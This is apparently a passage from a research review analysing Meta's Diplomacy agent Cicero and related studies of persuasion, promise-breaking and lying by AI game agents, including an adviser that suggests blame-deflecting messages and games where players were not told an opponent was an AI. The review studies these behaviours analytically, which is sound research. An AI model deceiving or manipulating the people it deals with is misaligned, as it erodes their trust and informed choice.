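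The human games came without such labels, so the researchers had to infer what each message was about. They trained a model to predict the moves that would follow if the conversation stopped after a given message. They left out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, and added artificial lines in which both players confirmed their orders. In a small test, the inferred moves included what the message discussed 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. They then trained the message writer to produce each human message from the board, the conversation, the inferred intent and the sender's rating. In play, Cicero always sets the rating to the highest of five levels, so that the model imitates roughly the top fifth of players.

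Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the writer in 126 situations. Both experts co-wrote the paper, but they didn't know which version had written each message.

| Information given to the writer | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality compared with an average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
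| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Intents clearly made messages fit the plan better, but the gain in high-quality messages was ten out of 126, which could be chance. The experts also didn't judge whether a message would persuade anyone, and a message can be accurate and fit the plan without being persuasive.

Cicero generates several candidate messages and filters them. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense. Researchers trained them to distinguish real messages from corrupted ones, such as a message with "Paris" changed to "Picardy". In games against people, these classifiers rejected 53% of candidates. Another filter rejects a message if sending it would make Cicero's planned move seem less likely, since such a message probably contradicts the plan. Simple rules remove repetitions, rude language and references to things Cicero has no information about, such as time zones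 or previous games.

Cicero also filters out messages that would hurt it. The model that writes its messages is given Cicero's real plan, so a message could reveal an attack to the victim. For each of eight candidate messages, Cicero recalculates what the recipient would do if the message were added to the conversation, then estimates how well its own planned orders would turn out. If the estimates for the best and worst candidates differ enough, it discards the bottom three and picks at random from the rest. The researchers set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. When experts compared accepted and rejected messages, they chose the accepted one in 62% of the cases where they had a preference.

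Cicero plans again after each message it sends or receives. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Cicero, as France, has offered England a truce. If England agrees to withdraw its fleet, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will do so, and pulls back its own fleet and armies. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero keeps attacking. If England agrees on condition that France also leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would expose it too much.

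When time runs out, Cicero submits its latest set of orders. These may differ from what it told another player minutes earlier, so it can break a promise that matched its plan when it sent the message.

### Where the two parts meet

The messages Cicero sends serve a plan that another part of the system has chosen, but the messages it receives help shape that plan. The model that reads messages supplies the planner's starting point, so the replies to France's truce offer changed Cicero's orders. Removing that model would change the strategy itself.

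The network that evaluates positions is more isolated from conversation. It learned through self-play without messages, because simulating millions of negotiations would have taken too much computation. It still reflects some effects of talk, since the human games behind it show which players tend to coordinate. Its input also includes recent moves, so it can learn that attacking a neighbour has consequences. But it can't account for a broken promise that leaves no trace in the moves.

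Brown and colleagues measured how much conversation helped Cicero coordinate with human players. They counted the support orders to or from a given player that matched a move another player actually made. Cicero averaged 2.6 per game with its final orders and would have averaged 2.1 with the orders it had planned before anyone spoke, so talking helped. Its human opponents averaged 3.5, although they scored much worse and so probably had fewer units to coordinate. This comparison, published with the original 2022 paper, already suggests that Cicero wins more than people do while coordinating less.

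### The 2022 league

Cicero played those 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. It faced 82 different people, with one copy of Cicero in each game. Players had five minutes to talk each turn, and a game ended after eight game years if nobody had won. A player's score depended on the square of the number of centres they held, as a share of the sum of the squares for all seven players.

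Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven players' scores add up to 100%. Cicero's average was 1.8 times an equal share. It ranked fourth among the 46 participants who played more than one game, which is the basis for the claim that it ranked in the top 10%. Among participants who played at least five games, only one person scored higher than Cicero, averaging 35% over 11 games.

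Users of the website are told in general terms that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told the players that one of their opponents in these games was an AI. The researchers feared that people would treat an opponent differently if they knew it was an AI. In an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to identify the agent to attack it. No message during the league games showed that anyone had recognised Cicero, though one player said afterwards that they were suspicious of one of its accounts.

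The short negotiation periods probably helped Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues think that time pressure made its mistakes less suspicious, and that longer negotiations would be harder for it. A person with five minutes for six conversations has to neglect somebody, but Cicero ran each conversation on a separate machine. A rule also made it try to write to every player on every turn of the first two game years. The researchers added such rules because expert players send almost two and a half times as many messages as the average player, so an agent that imitated the average player would send too few.

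### Is the weak persuasion built in?

The league results don't separate the effect of Cicero's messages from the effect of its moves. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), says people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other humans, but it gives no figures. It also says Cicero can recognise that it will need a particular player later in the game and plan how to win that player's favour.

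The scientific paper makes more modest claims and is the better guide, because it describes what the program computes. Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, with no model of how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The intents were also too simple for the planner to decide when to ask a question, reveal information or explain a move. Cicero's messages sometimes do these things because it learned from human messages that do. The researchers considered letting the planner control a message's tone as well, but richer intents would have been harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

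Cicero optimises what it asks for, but mostly imitates people when wording its requests. The filter that estimates a message's effect could have selected the most effective of the eight candidate messages, but the researchers deliberately used it only to discard the worst. During self-play, they rewarded Cicero for reaching good positions and never for persuading other players.

Nobody trained Cicero to persuade, so the gap that Wongkamjan and colleagues found in 2024 is less surprising, and it can't show how persuasive an AI trained for that would be. But Cicero's design doesn't fully explain the gap. A perfect imitation of good players should persuade about as well as they do, and Cicero managed only about half the human rate. Perhaps the imitation was poor, or Cicero's requests too obviously served its own interests. The people in the 2024 games also knew that they faced machines, which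 the league players didn't.

The design still allowed Cicero to persuade other players. In a test game against one of the paper's authors, Cicero was playing France and wanted Tunis, which Turkey refused to give up. Cicero suggested Serbia and Rome as alternatives. When Turkey called them impossible targets, Cicero laid out a sequence of fleet moves for taking Rome, and Turkey conceded the point. The researchers chose this example to show Cicero at its best, so it isn't evidence of how often such arguments worked.

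Cicero is therefore good evidence that an agent can play well while persuading badly. It is much weaker evidence that the two skills are hard to combine, because Meta optimised Cicero's play far more than its persuasion.

### Agents that divide the work differently

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses a general language model such as GPT-4 for both planning and writing messages, rather than a separate system for each. The agent first judges who is a friend or an enemy, then sets a longer-term goal and compares it with similar situations in its memory. Before replying to a message, it considers questions such as whether the other player is lying and whether to deceive them in return. It then chooses its orders. Richelieu learned from games against itself, stored as memories, and used no records of human games.

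In full-press games with three or four seats for each agent, Richelieu won about 6.8% of the time per seat and Cicero about 6.1%. The researchers typically ran 1,000 games per test, so the difference could be chance. Still, a single model with no Diplomacy training data roughly matched Cicero at a game with negotiation. The researchers added Richelieu's components one at a time. Longer-term goals raised its win rate against Cicero from 0.7% to 3.3%, and the negotiation steps then raised it only to 3.8%, though they also reduced its defeats from 65% to 57%. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the components were added, but better planning seems to have mattered more than better negotiation here too.

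DipLLM uses a language model only for strategy and sends no messages. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained the model to choose orders one unit at a time, guided by move values from piKL. In no-press games among a pool of agents, it averaged 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero, with both playing without search. The researchers estimate that it needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. The language model did need Diplomacy training to play well. Without it, and choosing all its orders at once, the model scored 0.2% against six copies of an older agent. With training and the unit-by-unit method, it scored 29.4%.

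A language model can thus do both the planning and the writing, and Meta chose to separate the two in Cicero with the tools it had in 2022. It is still unclear whether combining them makes an agent more persuasive, because neither Richelieu nor DipLLM played against people in these tests. Richelieu exchanged messages only with other machines, and DipLLM played without messages.

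## Experiments that take messages away or give them to human players

Cicero's league record can't separate the effect of its messages from the effect of its moves, so researchers have tried to separate them by experiment. They removed or scrambled the messages in games among copies of Cicero, and offered Cicero's moves and messages to human players as advice.

### Why watching games isn't enough

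The effect of talk is hard to measure by observation alone, because how much players talk depends partly on how the game is going. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied AI agents playing Among Us, in which a crew has to identify the impostors among its members and vote them out. Crews that managed to vote people out won far more often, but the amount of discussion had almost no relation to winning. Talk may have been useless, or it may have helped but been used more by crews in trouble, so that the two effects cancelled out. Choosing at random which crews may talk avoids this ambiguity.

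Messages can also look meaningful without affecting the recipient. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple games in which they could send each other symbols before acting. Some agents' symbols were informative about what they would do next but had no effect on the other agent, a pattern the researchers call positive signalling without positive listening. To measure listening, they propose substituting every possible message and recording how the recipient's choice of action changes.

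Cicero would probably pass that test, since when it played France and offered a truce, its orders depended on the reply. But a message can change what a player does without changing who wins. An experiment that removes messages and then counts supply centres measures how much the messages affected the result, and can miss their effect on players' moves.

Removing messages can mislead too. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) warns that agents may do worse without a channel even if they weren't using it to communicate, because the extra network capacity that came with it may have helped them learn. Silencing a language model can also remove the reasoning it would have written out while composing a message. A good control removes only the useful content of the messages and keeps as much of the original set-up as possible.

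### Cicero without useful messages

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries. In each game, they let three randomly chosen players exchange messages, and the other four played in silence. In 60 games, the three wrote to each other in ordinary English. In another 60, only messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, the researchers replaced the messages with random ones from old Diplomacy games, matched for the year and the countries of the sender and recipient. Each game stopped after 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of talk per turn.

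The researchers used a regression to estimate how each kind of message affected the final number of supply centres. Messages about game actions only did best, adding 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Neither ordinary English nor the restricted messages differed significantly from random ones. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6).

USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a university announcement of the study, took this as a sign that negotiation plays "little part in the model's Diplomacy talent". The result is more impressive because the comparison was with random messages instead of silence. Random messages could have hurt Cicero's play, since the model that reads its messages tends to take them at face value, as it did when Russia thanked England for an agreement that didn't exist. Even so, real conversation didn't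 clearly produce better results. Cicero's planner tends to discount messages that don't fit a player's interests, which may have protected it from the nonsense.

But the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The seven players share 34 centres, so the average player has just under five, and the top of the interval, 0.9, is nearly a fifth of that. Judging from the width of the interval, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one centre, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a gain of half a centre.

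Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that playing France had 14 times the effect of the best messages. The ratio isn't very informative, because it would be about three if the true effect of the messages were 0.9 and infinite if it were zero. The comparison also lacks a human benchmark. France is an unusually strong country, and good human negotiators might also gain less from talking than from being assigned France.

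Cicero had few chances to benefit from talk under this design. Only three of the seven players could send messages to each other, so only three of the 21 pairs of players could hold a conversation. The researchers chose the talkers at random, so the talkers could be countries with little immediate reason to negotiate, such as England and Turkey. A talker couldn't ask any of the four silent players for support, even when that support would have been useful.

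The players were also copies of one another, with the same planner and the same model of how people play, so each could forecast much of what the others would do without messages. People are harder to forecast, and there is some evidence that conversation helped Cicero when it played with them. In the 2022 league, its final support orders matched other players' moves more often than the orders it had planned before anyone spoke.

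So the 180 games show only that Cicero didn't need much from its messages when playing against itself. They don't support the claim by Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, in the USC Viterbi announcement that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". Supply centres measure results rather than reactions, and Cicero could have reacted to messages without benefiting.

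The direct test would be to restrict Cicero's messages in games against people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games in which Cicero would send only information about moves, to see whether it would win as often as it had in its 24 unrestricted games. That is probably too few games to tell, because even eight wins out of ten would be compatible with a true win rate from 44% to 97%.

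### Games in which silence is costly

Talk can still be useful when a model plays against copies of itself. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) ran a similar comparison in Welfare Diplomacy, a variant in which players earn points each year for having more supply centres than units. Disarming therefore earns points, but it is only safe if the neighbours don't attack. There is no single winner, and the games lasted four in-game years. The language model gemma-4-31B played all seven countries, with real conversation, no messages or random messages. Joint welfare, on a measure that rewards an even distribution as well as a high total, was highest with real conversation, though the researchers ran each version only five times.

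The difference from Cicero could come from the game, which rewards agreements more than ordinary Diplomacy does. It could also come from the agent, because Cicero has a planner that predicts the other players' moves, and a language model without one may depend more on those players telling it their plans.

One result hints that talking can hurt a strong planner in ordinary Diplomacy. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several older language models, one at a time, as Russia against the same set of opponents, with and without negotiation. OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 centres without negotiation and 10 with it, while GPT-4o went from 15 to 17. The paper suggests that negotiating disrupted o1's planning, but talking may instead have allowed its opponents to combine against it. Each figure appears to come from a single game, so the difference could also be due to chance.

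Much better evidence comes from Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly werewolves. They kill someone every night, and every day the whole village votes on whom to eliminate. One villager, the Seer, can learn another player's role each night. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten language models play 270 games with discussion, then replayed the games without it, keeping the same models in the same seats and roles. In a third version, each player wrote out its reasoning privately instead of speaking, to test whether the models were benefiting from the reasoning rather than from each other's messages.

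| | Werewolves' win rate, all models | GPT-5-mini's win rate as the villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 56% | 96% |
| Private reasoning only | 69% | 22% |
| No discussion | 73% | 30% |

Private reasoning made little difference, so the villagers' advantage came from what they told one another. Without discussion, the Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time because it had its own information, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as voting at random.

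Removing discussion did less harm in Resistance, in which hidden spies try to sabotage missions. The spies' win rate rose from 59% to 70%. Players can still learn from who proposes which team, who approves it and whether the mission fails. In Dead Last, however, the three finalists have to propose the same division of a prize without seeing each other's proposals. They agreed in 40% of finals with discussion and in 2% without it.

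This helps explain the Cicero result. Talk is most useful when a player, like the Seer, knows something that others can't work out and wants them to know it. In Diplomacy, everyone can see the whole board, and the main thing hidden is what the players intend to do. Copies of Cicero can largely predict each other's intentions, so they have little to tell each other. Human opponents' intentions are harder to predict, so the 180 games probably understate how useful talk is among people.

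The Werewolf experiment also offers evidence on whether the two skills are separate. Without discussion, the ten models ranked in almost the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 725 rating points to 232. If skill at talking were unrelated to a model's other abilities, removing discussion should have changed the order more. But the models ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini, and most abilities would probably improve together across such a range. Comparing equally capable models would be a stricter test.

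The benefit of talking can depend on whether players speak at the same time or in turn. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) analysed 7,416 games of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, played mostly among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. In all nine set-ups tested, citizens identified mafia members better when all players wrote their statements at the same time than when they played in silence. With 46 players, citizens won 70% of games with simultaneous statements and 29% of silent games. Most of this advantage disappeared when players spoke one after another.

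One reason appears in the players' first games, before they had any experience, when 91% of the citizens announced that they were citizens but only 30% of the mafia did. Saying nothing was therefore suspicious, and players voted out a mafia member on the first day three times as often as chance would predict. When players spoke in turn, mafia members could hear these announcements and copy them. Only 2% of them claimed to be citizens if nobody had done so before them, but 39% did after three such claims. Turn-taking also drew attention to whoever spoke first, who was usually innocent and was often voted out.

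Even with simultaneous statements, the useful signal didn't last long. The agents passed strategy notes from each game to the next, and within two or three games most citizens had stopped announcing their role. With 70 players, each reading only eight statements a day, the citizens identified the mafia less accurately than they did without messages. A single test of an agent with and without messages therefore measures only the value of one way of talking, among players with a given level of experience.

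### Lending Cicero's skills to people

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus. It tracks a human player's game and computes what Cicero would do in that player's place. It can suggest moves, messages or both, and it updates its suggestions whenever the player sends a message. Each turn, the researchers randomly assigned every player to receive move advice, message advice, both or neither.

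The study included 12 games with 41 players, two to five per game, and Cicero also played as an opponent. The novices came from university board game clubs and had never played Diplomacy. The veterans came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments.

| | Move suggestions | Accepted | Message suggestions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

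Novices were about five times as likely to accept a suggested move as a suggested message, and veterans about twice as likely. But acceptance is a crude measure of influence, so these ratios don't establish that Cicero's moves were good and its messages poor. When Pholus suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", one player wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?", a more polite form of the same message. Gu and colleagues found many such near-copies. Novices' orders also matched the suggested moves much more often than the acceptance rate implies. On average, 80% of their individual orders agreed with the advice at the start of a turn. Agreement was about 10% lower by the end of the turn, after the players had talked, so conversation may have drawn them away from Cicero's plan.

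In one game, a player controlling Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. Pholus suggested messages to Russia that feigned ignorance and deflected the blame. The player ignored them and asked Turkey for support to hold Warsaw, received it and kept the city. One selected example proves little about Pholus's advice in general, but this player's advantage came from knowing whom to ask. In a survey, participants said that the suggested messages were useful for quick, simple exchanges but less useful for specific plans, and that they often didn't fit the player's alliances. Similarly, Pholus might advise a player who wanted an alliance to make a hostile move against the intended ally.

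Cicero won eight of the 12 games. If each of the 41 players filled one of the 84 seats, Cicero held the other 43 and would have won about six games by chance, so eight wins is not clearly better than its share. It had clearly done better than its share in the 24 games without an adviser. The advice may have helped people catch up, but the two sets of games had different players, and 12 games are too few to tell.

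Gu and colleagues estimated the effect of the advice with a regression that predicted how many supply centres a player gained or lost in a turn, controlling for the country, the stage of the game and whether the player was a novice. Move advice had a slight positive association with gains, and players who received both kinds of advice gained the most. Message advice on its own had a negative coefficient. The coefficient for no advice was about −0.05 centres per turn, which would add up to −0.7 centres over 14 turns.

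The paper gives no error margins for these estimates, and they are probably wide. It reports 1,070 player turns, but 41 people playing for about three hours at ten minutes per turn would complete only about 740. The total presumably includes Cicero's turns or the short phases for retreats and builds. Splitting 740 turns evenly among four kinds of advice gives 185 each. If a player's gain typically varies by about 0.7 centres from turn to turn, an average over 185 turns has a standard error of about 0.05, which is as large as the only coefficient whose size the paper states.

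The way the experiment counts gains is also biased against messages. A well-placed order can win a centre immediately, but a friendly message may only help three turns later, when the neighbour decides not to attack. The player may be getting no advice on that later turn, and the regression will attribute the gain to that turn.

Players can receive Cicero's move advice and its messages separately, but if the pattern is real, the value of one depends on whether they also have the other. If the two benefits simply added up, messages would help a player without move advice as much as a player with it. Gu and colleagues found that adding messages to move advice helped, so the benefits would not simply add up if messages alone were worse than no advice. The coefficients for those two conditions don't establish that messages alone were worse, because both are negative and only the one for no advice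 is reported with a number.

Suggested messages may need good moves to be effective, because Pholus bases them on the orders the player has entered. A novice with a bad plan would therefore get a well-written request for help with it. If England grants the request, it wastes a unit and has less reason to listen next time. If the novice also gets move advice, the plan may improve before they ask anyone to join it. On this account, Cicero's strategic skill helps it persuade other players because its requests are worth granting, even though a separate part of the system writes the words.

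## Persuasion, promises and lies measured in games against people

As an adviser, Cicero could influence a game only when a human used its suggestions. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which it wrote to people directly, and they recorded enough about every turn to check whether its messages changed anyone's orders.

### What the researchers recorded

People filled 69 of the seats, and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Games usually ended after 14 movement turns, and players had ten minutes to talk on each turn. Of the 27,665 messages sent, Cicero wrote 20,270 and people wrote 7,395, or about 205 per Cicero seat and 107 per human seat. This difference affects most of the rates the researchers report.

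Before the talking began on each turn, people entered the orders they planned to give. For Cicero, the researchers logged the moves its planner had chosen at that point. People labelled each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which opponents were machines.

The researchers trained a program to work out what each message proposed or promised by converting it into abstract meaning representation, a structured diagram of who does what to whom. Annotators first converted 8,878 remarks from earlier human games by hand. About half, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained no move. The trained program scored 66.6 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the annotators, so it misread many messages.

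### Defining persuasion and broken commitments

Take the example in which England asks Germany to send its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden. Let *P* be the set of orders Germany planned before the talk, *F* the set it finally submitted, and *a* the order England suggested. England has persuaded Germany if

*a* ∉ *P* and *a* ∈ *F*.

A suggestion succeeds if Germany does what England suggested and wasn't already planning to do it. The success rate is the number of successful suggestions divided by the number of suggestions.

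Now let *c* be an order that Germany tells England it will give. Agreeing to England's suggestion counts as telling England this. Germany has broken a commitment if

*c* ∉ *F*.

Suppose that Germany agrees to go to Sweden. What counts then depends on its earlier plan and its final order.

| Germany's plan before the talk | Germany's final order | Did England persuade Germany? | Did Germany break a commitment? |
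|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | Yes | No |
| Sweden | Sweden | No | No |
| North Sea | Norway, attacking England | No | Yes |
| North Sea | Denmark, defending against France | No | Yes |

In the last row, Germany may have meant what it said and changed its mind when France became a threat. Wongkamjan and colleagues still count this as deception, because England may have relied on the agreement. In the second row, England gets no credit even if its promise of support was the only thing that kept Germany from dropping the plan. A lot of good diplomacy is like this, because a player who convinces a neighbour to leave a border alone, or to stay loyal for another year, may never suggest a particular order.

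The persuasion measure can also count a player as having persuaded another when something else changed the other player's mind. If France had also suggested Sweden to Germany, or Germany had decided against the North Sea on its own, England would still count as having persuaded Germany.

### How much better Cicero played

Cicero's 20 wins are hard to explain by the fact that it held 59% of the seats. If every seat were equally likely to win, the probability of Cicero winning at least 20 games would be about 1% on a simple binomial model. Cicero won from 20% of its seats and people won from 6% of theirs, compared with an expected 14% for each if all seats were equal.

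The countries assigned to people also slightly favoured them. They played France, the strongest country in games among copies of Cicero, 14 times and England only five times. But Cicero's copies may have coordinated easily with one another because they all planned in the same way. In the 2022 league, Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share even without copies to work with.

The average number of supply centres at the end of the game shows where the people lost ground.

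| Country | Humans | Cicero | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Cicero did better than people with every country, but Austria and Turkey account for two-thirds of its total lead if each country counts equally. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people come closer to Cicero's results with countries that need careful coordination of fleets and armies, such as Italy, than with simpler ones, such as Austria. Italy is a doubtful example, since the gap there is small partly because Cicero did poorly. People played each country only about ten times, so a few early eliminations could also have produced much of the pattern.

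### Who persuaded whom

People and Cicero suggested moves at about the same rate, in roughly 8% of their messages. How often these suggestions succeeded depended on both the sender and the recipient.

| Sender | Success with humans | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

The program that detected persuasion was fairly reliable. When experts checked a sample of about 4,800 messages, 81% of the cases it flagged were real (its precision), and it found 72% of the real cases (its recall). Errors of that size wouldn't make one sender look twice as persuasive as another unless they mostly affected one sender's messages. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap either. The rates imply about 38 successes in 180 attempts between humans and 61 in 560 by Cicero, a difference of about three standard errors if the attempts were independent. Many attempts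 come from the same games and people, though, so the true uncertainty is larger.

However, a success rate per attempt isn't the same as influence over a game. Cicero wrote more, so it also asked more often. From the number of people in each game, one can work out that there were about 140 cases of one human being able to write to another, and about 270 of a Cicero being able to write to a human. Dividing the successes by these numbers gives about 0.27 changed plans per human relationship and 0.22 per relationship with Cicero. So over a whole game, Cicero changed a given person's plans nearly as often as another human did. (Wongkamjan and colleagues write in a footnote that humans made more attempts per game, which looks like a slip, because their own message counts imply the opposite.)

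Cicero's extra requests may explain some of its low success rate. A person with ten minutes and six neighbours will tend to ask for what matters most or what the other player is likely to grant. Cicero had time to ask for more, and its additional requests may have been weaker. This wouldn't make Cicero a good persuader, but "half as persuasive" describes its average request better than its total effect.

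The right-hand column of the table shows that when the listener was Cicero, humans were barely more persuasive than Cicero was, and the difference could easily be chance. Cicero's messages could still be worse than human ones, because Cicero is an unusual listener. Its planner changes course mainly when a message alters its forecast of the moves on that turn, so a human who spends ten minutes building goodwill may persuade another human without changing Cicero's plan. Alternatively, people may have been reacting to the sender being a machine. Cicero couldn't react in this way because, as Bakhtin and colleagues describe its design, it makes no distinction between human and machine partners.

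### Who broke promises, and who seemed to

The measures of honesty give a more confusing picture. Only people labelled messages, so some of the cells are empty.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Lies, according to the sender | Lies, according to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | |
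| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | | |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, yet it broke fewer commitments per message than they did. These suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying, because recipients spotted only five of the 45 lies that humans admitted telling other humans. They called 7.1% of all human messages lies, so they would have caught about three by labelling the same share at random.

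The claim that Cicero broke fewer promises than people depends on counting broken promises per message. Human players broke an average of 1.4 commitments each per game, and Cicero broke 1.3, which is nearly the same. It would be better to divide by the number of commitments each player made, because small talk adds to the message count but contains no promises to break.

The program that detected broken commitments was also much less reliable than the one for persuasion. In the sample that experts checked, only 20 of the 39 messages it flagged were real cases, a precision of 0.51, and it missed another eight. In one false alarm, Turkey offered Italy a deal if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy replied, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged". The program classified this as a promise to move to Serbia and recorded a betrayal when Italy did not. If such errors were equally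 common in everyone's messages, the true gap between people and Cicero would be proportionally wider than the reported one. The gap would be narrower if the errors were more common in human messages, perhaps because people write less predictably.

The program also missed the kinds of deception that matter most in Diplomacy. It looked back only as far as the previous message, and it checked moves rather than relationships. When Turkey (Cicero) proposed an alliance, Italy (a human) answered "Of course!" without meaning it, and no order could contradict the lie. In another game, Germany agreed during a long conversation to keep units away from its border with France, then moved into the Ruhr.

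Broken commitments and admitted lies barely overlapped. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages sent by people, who had marked 75 of them as lies. The experts judged 16 messages deceptive, and only three of those were among the 75. For example, the player controlling France marked an agreement to keep Burgundy clear as true and then moved there. The player may well have been sincere when writing the message.

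People lied more often to Cicero than to each other, but the published percentages make the difference look larger than it was. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that lies to Cicero made up 3.7% of human messages and lies to humans 0.6%, a ratio of about six to one. Both percentages are shares of all 7,395 messages that people sent, and people sent more than twice as many to Cicero as to each other. When lies are counted as a share of the messages each group received, the rates are 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for humans, as shown in the table, a ratio of about 2.7 to one.

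The researchers think people lied more to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold grudges. USC Viterbi wrote in its announcement that people lied to Cicero more "once they recognized it as an AI", but the paper gives only totals for whole games, so it doesn't establish that the lying increased after players recognized Cicero.

### Why honesty isn't evidence of inability

In their abstract, Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute Cicero's limits to "AI's difficulty with deception and persuasion". This is a reasonable reading of the results for persuasion but not for deception, because Meta's researchers built Cicero to be honest.

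Bakhtin and colleagues based Cicero's messages on its real plan to maximise honesty and coordination, and they describe the result as "largely honest and helpful". Cicero can still break a commitment by changing its plan, but it has no step in which it decides to say something false. Such a system would probably deceive rarely whether or not its language model could lie convincingly.

The 24 games did not include a fair test of that ability. Such a test would give the message writer a false plan, so that it wrote to England as if Germany were moving to Sweden while the planner sent the fleet to Norway. The researchers would then record how often England believed the messages.

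Designing Cicero to be honest may have hurt its conversation in another way. People seldom announce an attack to the victim, so the human games contained few honest messages from players with hostile plans. Bakhtin and colleagues found that when Cicero's plan was hostile, its dialogue model sometimes faced a situation unlike those in its training data. That could have produced some of the strange messages that led Jonathan May, a co-author of the 2024 study, to tell USC Viterbi that what Cicero says over a game is "garbage". He added that its messages don't reflect what it is doing. This is hard to reconcile with the low rate of broken commitments, unless most of the mismatch was in talk about alliances and intentions that the program couldn't check.

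### Did people resist the machine or its messages?

The main rival explanation for Cicero's low success rate is that people who know or suspect they are talking to a machine may resist it whatever it writes. The 10.9% would then partly reflect that resistance, not just how persuasive Cicero's messages were.

Some of the results fit this explanation well. People distrusted Cicero's messages more than their record of spotting lies justified, and they felt freer to lie to it. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players. More than half disagreed that they enjoyed talking with the AIs. But people would also rate the AIs poorly if they wrote badly, so the survey doesn't separate the two explanations.

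Players in the 2022 league didn't know they were facing an AI. The researchers didn't record people's plans before each conversation, so the league has no persuasion rate to compare with the 2024 one. It still provides some evidence against the rival explanation, because Cicero's support orders matched other players' moves less often than its opponents' did, even though those opponents took it for a human.

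Experiments in simpler games can isolate the effect of the label. In the one most like Diplomacy, three players divide 12 points, and any two can agree on a split that leaves the third with nothing. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played this game in fixed groups for ten rounds. The screen described each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human, and nobody could see their own label. Any difference in treatment therefore came from the label, not from how an AI behaves.

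In mixed groups, players with an AI label earned about 18% less than those with a human label. They were included in the final agreement less often (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%), but worse terms reduced their earnings more than exclusion did. When players with a human label faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds, and it was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person.

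*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) found a similar penalty in five two-player games. ChatGPT sometimes decided for a participant, and the other player made separate choices for when ChatGPT decided and when the participant did.

| What people did | Human deciding | ChatGPT deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
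| Cooperated when betrayal would pay more (prisoner's dilemma) | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated when it paid only if both did (stag hunt) | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most common option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer when splitting a sum | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Asking each person for both answers may have encouraged people to treat the two cases differently. More important for Cicero, the penalty disappeared when people didn't know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, even though they expected that others would often hand decisions to ChatGPT.

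The 2024 Diplomacy players were somewhere between these conditions. They knew that some players were machines but had to work out which ones. First-time opponents of Cicero reached an F-score of 0.77 by the end, no better than they would have scored by accusing everyone of being a machine. In the survey, only 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs. If uncertainty protects a machine from the penalty, it should have protected Cicero somewhat, at least in the early turns.

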